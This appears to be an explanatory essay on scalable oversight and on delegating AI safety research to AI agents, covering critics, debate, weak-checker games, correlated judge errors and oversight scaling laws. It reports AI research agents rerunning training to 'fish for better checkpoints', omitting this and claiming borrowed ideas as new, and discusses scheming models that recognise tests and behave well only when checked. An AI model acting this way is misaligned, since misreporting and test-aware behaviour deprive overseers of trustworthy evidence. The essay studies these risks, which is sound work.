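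Kenton and colleagues first had to limit the length of the criticisms. In early trials, these grew longer until the critic won on almost every question, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is a partial exception because it provides a single criticism, the kind of help that most benefited Elasky and colleagues' judges, although people often decide what to do about it.

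### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to train a model to summarise books. The model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. The people who trained it compared each summary only with the text it condensed, so they did not need to read the whole book.

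People who had read the books then rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. About 5 per cent of the summaries scored 6, the typical score for summaries written by people, and 15 per cent scored 5. Many read like lists of events. Every part of a summary could be accurate even if the whole didn't convey what the book was about, so someone who checks only the parts will miss this fault.

Errors in judging the parts also add up. If a verdict depends on ten parts and a person judges each correctly 95 per cent of the time, she will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming her errors are independent.

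When a task is split, some parts may be almost as hard to judge as the whole. Someone checking whether the booking tool protects customers' privacy could list the pages that show personal details and test whether each requires a login, but they would still have to judge whether the shop should keep telephone numbers for a year. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. Wu's experiment is old, and there is less evidence for splitting tasks than for critics or debate.

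### Reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train an AI model to make its work easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they trained a model only to get school mathematics problems right, its solutions became harder to follow. People with little time made nearly twice as many errors judging them.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model together with a smaller one, the checker, which learned to predict whether a solution was right. In some rounds the larger model learned to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and in others it learned to write wrong ones that would pass as correct, which gave the checker practice at spotting them. After several repetitions, people could also judge the correct solutions more accurately. But the model solved fewer problems than when they trained it for correctness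 alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a checker can follow, so the solver doesn't have to give up accuracy for clarity. The rewritten solutions seemed easier to check, but nobody has yet measured whether people judge them more accurately. The rewriting model must also preserve the solver's reasoning. If it repairs a bad argument without saying so, as ChatGPT did when Bastounis and colleagues asked it to translate a false proof, the reader will approve reasoning that the solver never used.

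### Who checks the checker?

A second model is a good check only if it notices the errors that the first one makes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap. They started from an existing measure, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and corrects for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

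Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree in this sense on 82 per cent of questions by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 94 per cent, the measure is 0.12 divided by 0.18, or about 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7 per cent of questions, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. If one model checks the other's answers by comparing them with its own, it will share 7 of every 10 errors it is supposed to catch. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence.

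In one experiment, nine AI models judged the answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Meta model's, although the Meta model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41).

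Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model to check the work may therefore help less than a client would hope. Knight and Leveson similarly found that programs written by separate teams did not fail independently. The 130 models date from 2024 or earlier and answered multiple-choice questions, so today's coding agents could share more or fewer errors.

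At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. To look for signs that it overlooks its own errors, Trębacz and colleagues compare its reviews of AI-written and human-written code. Programmers acted on 46 per cent of its comments on AI-written changes and 53 per cent of those on human-written ones. With less computing time, it also missed more of the known problems in AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that it reviewed both kinds of code about equally well, but they could not directly count the errors it missed both as writer and as reviewer.

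### When the overseer falls further behind

The gap in ability between a checker and the model it checks may grow as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a wider gap would affect oversight in four games where a weaker model tries to keep a stronger one in check. The paper measures general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven.

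Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a gap of 400 points, the overseer would judge a debate correctly 51.7 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent. It would find the culprit among the players of a party game 13.5 per cent of the time, catch a flaw deliberately hidden in code 10.0 per cent of the time, and contain an AI system trying to escape in a simulated crisis 9.4 per cent of the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

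Models of intermediate ability can help, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Small steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. If four steps each succeed independently 90 per cent of the time, all four will succeed only about 66 per cent of the time.

These figures come from trend lines fitted to games between models from early 2025 or before, and the stronger model had instructions to defeat its overseer. They are weak evidence of how often a checker would miss an honest mistake in a payroll program. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the debate game, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

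### Work without a right answer

The clearest successes so far involve programming problems, logic puzzles, mathematics and factual statements. Researchers choose such tasks because they have known answers, which make it possible to tell whether a judge has improved. It is much less clear whether the methods help with fuzzy tasks, on which competent judges may disagree. Elasky and colleagues call this an open question for their own method. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models persuaded a judge more when they argued for what they already believed, but this does not show that they helped the judge to judge well.

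The closest result on fuzzy tasks comes from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). Ye and Benton trained one model to write short stories and another to plan AI safety experiments. A weak grader scored the work during training, and they retrained the grader using occasional detailed comments from an expert. For the experiment plans, this method matched the improvement from training on the expert's own scores, with a tenth as many expert judgements. For the stories, it achieved about 80 per cent of that improvement with as little as a twentieth as many. Training with the weak grader alone achieved 39 per cent of the improvement for the plans and 8 per cent for the stories.

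The "expert" was a stronger AI model, so the experiment shows that a weak grader can learn a stronger model's standards, but not that the stories and plans were good. The method is also meant for cases where an expert can judge the work but has no time to judge all of it, so it would not help a client whose experts can't tell good work from bad.

Scientific review combines fuzzy questions with checkable ones. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding places where a paper's code didn't match its text. One thought a paper's human reviewers were very good, and that the AI reviewers surpassed them only in checking the code.

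## Can AI safety research be delegated to AI?

AI companies plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research meant to make later AI systems safe. Much of this is alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. The company is the client for this research, and if it misses a mistake, it could release a dangerous model that it believes is safe.

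Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a typical version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. People first build agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The agents then help to study the next, more capable generation. This research leads to a safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new model is not scheming. If that likelihood is high enough, the new agents help to study the generation after that. The agents do more of the research each time, until people mostly judge the results, much as a funding body judges the research it has paid for.

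The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) why companies might need to delegate safety research to AI. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slower human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time unless companies hold back development.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the automation of AI research has gone. Anthropic says people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work with its model Claude, according to The Decoder. But *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all the evidence on this automation comes from what companies choose to disclose.

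### A client who wants seven red lines

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues that the main obstacle to delegating alignment research is likely to be the ignorance of the people delegating it. He uses the comedy sketch "The Expert" to make this argument. In the sketch, a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

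An ignorant client may misunderstand the expert. In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, and trusts the answer. None of them notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth was writing about early models, and he expected the mistakes people actually make to be subtler.

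Such a client also can't pick a real expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argued that a company run by people with bad taste can't hire a good designer, because they can't judge a portfolio and can't rely on awards, which mostly follow fashion. A developer chooses an AI "expert" by rewarding some behaviour in training, and she will reward both expert reasoning about alignment and confident imitations of it if she can't tell them apart.

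Finally, the client doesn't notice that she has failed. People usually improve a product by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but they can't do this if nothing seems wrong.

Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves first. He thinks even incomplete knowledge would help. Better displays could also prevent some misunderstandings. He recalls an aeroplane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear when landing, because its lever looked just like the flap lever next to it. Adding a little rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs such a display has to know which mistakes people are likely to make.

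Several readers objected that this argument would also rule out delegation that works. One wrote that no individual could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet companies produce both by dividing up the work. Wentworth answered that delegation tends to succeed when the work is fairly standardised and other experts can tell when someone is doing it badly. His uncle, who is in the septic business, had paid for an app to keep track of customers, and it turned out slow and buggy. The uncle could see that the app was slow, but he couldn't tell beforehand which developers were competent, and he couldn't afford to keep paying for apps until he found one who was.

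Another reader thought that a client only needs to be able to check the result. For example, President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without knowing how to build a rocket. By the same reasoning, if nobody can check whether a model is aligned, people shouldn't trust a solution from human researchers either. Wentworth largely agreed but added that people can learn to check more as they understand the subject better.

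A later review of the essay argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer points out that if this were false, someone who solved alignment would have no better chance of convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. But the reviewer also worries that a reckless company might ask its AI system for a plan, get a reckless one and follow it.

AI companies are less ignorant than the client in the sketch, because they employ people who have studied alignment for years. Wentworth's argument is strongest where these researchers disagree, since the company then has no expert whose judgement settles the matter. Its overall importance depends on how much of alignment research is disputed in this way.

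### Why an AI researcher's errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues try to identify which parts of alignment research people evaluate poorly. They argue that delegating this research to AI agents could fail even if the agents are not scheming.

They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks have no such standard, but some are still easy to judge. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

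Physicists corrected this mistake because experiments could expose it. In alignment, a company can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much the results show about the powerful model. This is a fuzzy task, and if the judgement is too optimistic, the company may discover its mistake only after releasing the model.

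Human researchers make such mistakes as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents may be harder to find:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is taking a test. A reviewer may not think to look for this.
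- Agents that share a model and training data may repeat the same mistake across many studies.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, which makes it harder to see how the errors in different studies are connected.
- Some arguments about very capable AI may be too difficult for any human to follow.

The first reason has experimental support, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after the models had trained on approval. The third fits the evidence that models tend to make similar errors. The last is a guess about future systems. Nobody has shown that AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human research. This would be hard to measure, because researchers can count only the errors they find.

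### Five studies and one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose researchers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. They run five studies that a model that isn't scheming would always pass.

All five studies assume that the model can't tell when it is taking a test. There is a 10 per cent chance that this is wrong, in which case a scheming model would behave well and pass all five. If the assumption is right, each study has a two in three chance of catching a scheming model. Taken alone, each study therefore has a 60 per cent chance (0.9 × 2/3) of catching one, as it correctly reports.

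The model passes all five. An assessor who treats the studies as independent calculates that a scheming model would do this with a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent. The chance that the model is scheming then seems to be

0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) ≈ 0.26 per cent.

But the studies are not independent, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others. The probability that a scheming model passes all five is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^5, or about 10.4 per cent. This raises the chance that the model is scheming to 2.5 per cent, about ten times the estimate that assumes independence.

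| How the assessor treats the assumption | Chance of scheming after five passes | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate risk in each study | 0.26% | 0.003% |
| As one risk that all the studies share | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| As false | 20% | 20% |

Five more studies of the same kind make the first assessor almost certain that the model is safe, although they add hardly any information. If the model can recognise tests, none of the studies is evidence that it is safe.

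The shared assumption is easy to see in this example, but in a real body of research it may be one that nobody has written down. An assessor could rely on a few key studies instead, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that she would then depend on whoever chose them. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. They think existing methods such as debate don't solve the problem, because these methods don't combine uncertain and connected pieces of evidence well.

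Their argument depends heavily on the claim that a company can't safely learn from a wrong assessment. If slightly misaligned models tend to misbehave in small ways that people notice, companies can correct some of their mistakes before a more capable model makes those mistakes dangerous, but they can't do this if the first serious sign of misalignment is a catastrophe.

### Starting with the research that people can judge

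Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can already judge much alignment research. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

The easiest kind, which he calls "number-go-up", is research whose main question is whether a score has improved. In 2026 Anthropic gave agents a problem of this kind. A small model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels. Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the larger one would be right 80 per cent of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the larger model reaches 75 per cent with the small model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. The agents tried to increase that share. Each training run took less than two hours, so they could test many ideas.

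"Normal science", such as biology, raises fuzzier questions, including whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But scientists can run further experiments, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith puts much of today's alignment research in this category, such as the finding that models trained to write insecure code also behave badly in other ways.

"Conceptual research" deals with questions that experiments and mathematics cannot settle by the time people need the answers, so people can only think and argue about them. Examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in fields that can test or prove their claims. Some alignment research is also conceptual, such as working out what might go wrong with systems that nobody has built.

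Carlsmith proposes starting by automating the first two kinds and using the agents to find better ways to judge the third. The agents could, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which methods help people find them.

He also wants people to judge both a piece of work and how it came about. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unable to invent such a story. If Bob were vastly more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Researchers could train an AI agent on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still judge, which would give them some idea of how it will do on problems they can't. A scheming agent could make this evidence misleading by behaving well only where people can check.

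A reader of the essay objected that normal science also needs conceptual judgement, and gave the example of two experiments on how quickly the body reabsorbs a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. One gave about 1 millisecond and the other about 10, and repeating them would confirm both numbers. The reader thought one team had wrongly assumed it was measuring reabsorption, and somebody had to think of that possibility. Carlsmith replied that scientists can probably test it once somebody has suggested it.

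The reader objected that an AI reviewer can also fail to suggest anything. A scientist can usually check a reviewer's claim that a paper has overlooked an important idea, but she has nothing to check if it reports that nothing is missing. I think this describes the risk correctly, and the same applies to a safety assessment that lists no serious concerns.

Carlsmith accepts that any safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. His hope depends on research that people can test being enough to produce agents that do conceptual work as well as the best human researchers, and he is cautiously optimistic that it is.

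### Rewarding good reasoning instead of right answers

If people who don't understand alignment train agents to study it, the agents may learn their trainers' mistakes. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" in *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025). He proposes that developers reward agents for how they reason, such as whether they change their minds in response to evidence and identify important uncertainties.

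The people who score the agents should not already have strong opinions about the answers, so Clymer would ask how student loan policies affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal. He compares the scorers to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone by brushing the ice but don't have to place it on the target themselves. When a company has to decide whether to release a model, several agents trained in slightly different ways would research the question, debate it and give a combined answer.

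Clymer proposes testing the method by withholding from the agents everything published after a certain date, then checking whether they can forecast later events and rediscover important results. AI systems have come close to passing the forecasting part, since they now predict events about as well as professionals.

Clymer's critics replied that the danger is work that looks good because its flaws are subtle. One of them found that correcting a model's mathematics took longer than doing it from scratch. Clymer answered that agents that honestly try to improve their work will look for subtle flaws too. He grants that the method fails if agents aim only for approval, because they will then reason well where people can judge them and elsewhere say what people like to hear. The agents must start out roughly honest and stay that way as the questions get harder, and the training can't guarantee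 either.

### When to let the agents take over

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the point at which people stop checking most of the work. It uses "defer" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, and also make the strategic decisions.

Redwood, an AI safety organisation, would hand safety research over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable systems are harder to check and more likely to scheme. Waiting for them would also save little time, because systems about as capable as the best human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast.

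The first systems would only need to be honest and competent enough to make their successors more so, and those would do the same for the next generation. Redwood calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems fall short of it, flaws could grow from one generation to the next. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but doesn't know how hard it is to reach, and this uncertainty matters more than anything else in the proposal.

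Companies would mainly test a system's behaviour to find out whether it was good enough. Redwood assumes that the companies have first ruled out scheming and other reasons a system might behave differently in tests. The five invented studies depended on the same assumption, so a company would need separate evidence that it holds.

Redwood Research would hand safety research over to AI once deferring to it seemed better than the alternatives, which could be before it is safe. A company that expects a reckless rival to overtake it might reasonably defer while the risk is still extremely high. Redwood says that a rushed handover would pose huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

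### What happened when agents tried to do research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an October 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test much like the second half of Clymer's. Two models each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and were asked to invent a better way to train AI models. Researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither model had seen it or had internet access.

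GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, or 35 per cent on a more generous reading. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement. This result may understate what such models can do, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and single runs typically land about 2 points above or below that (a standard deviation of 2). The best of 20 runs will then score nearly 54 on average. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports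 also presented borrowed ideas as new.

This research was of Carlsmith's easiest kind, with a clear score, yet someone who read only the reports would still have been misled. Owen and Bye found the problem because they could read the models' working notes and knew what a real improvement looked like. They concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

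In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested less clearly defined work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one of which was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on using the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would conference submissions, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

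The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was much worse. In the second project, the agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

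An AI reviewer had raised the same objection. In both projects, the AI reviews found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. The agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient outside reviewer, an AI tool from Stanford. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that nobody should trust this tool's reviews in isolation.

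The agents did better at checking facts. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. They found no significant cheating. Epoch AI's experience may have differed because its models were trying to raise a score, while these agents were writing a paper for critical readers.

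For a safety assessment, the failure to rank flaws is the most worrying result. The assessor has to decide whether a weakness is a detail or a reason not to release the model, and she can't do that from a list of weaknesses alone, even a complete one. The AI reviewers may also be less perceptive than they seem, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

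Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. But when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Agents that can only do the engineering would still be useful. In the discussion of Clymer's essay, one participant estimated that cheap, fast agents without any interesting ideas might speed up safety research five to ten times. Another answered that this would require more than 90 per cent of the research to be work of that kind. The arithmetic supports this. Even if agents did their share instantly, people would still have to do the rest, so the research would go at most ten times as fast if agents did 90 per cent of it, and at most twice as fast if they did half.

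METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested two skills closer to conceptual research. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, they were still improving exponentially on tasks with automatic checks.

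Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the study of the two unpublished papers, so this is not independent confirmation. It also doesn't show that the gap will last. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* leaves open how quickly better training could close the gap, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly.

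Kapoor and colleagues also argue that safety should not depend entirely on alignment. They want a broad range of defences and consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. If other defences could contain a misaligned model, a company might survive a mistaken safety assessment and learn from it, which Bowkis and colleagues fear it could not do.
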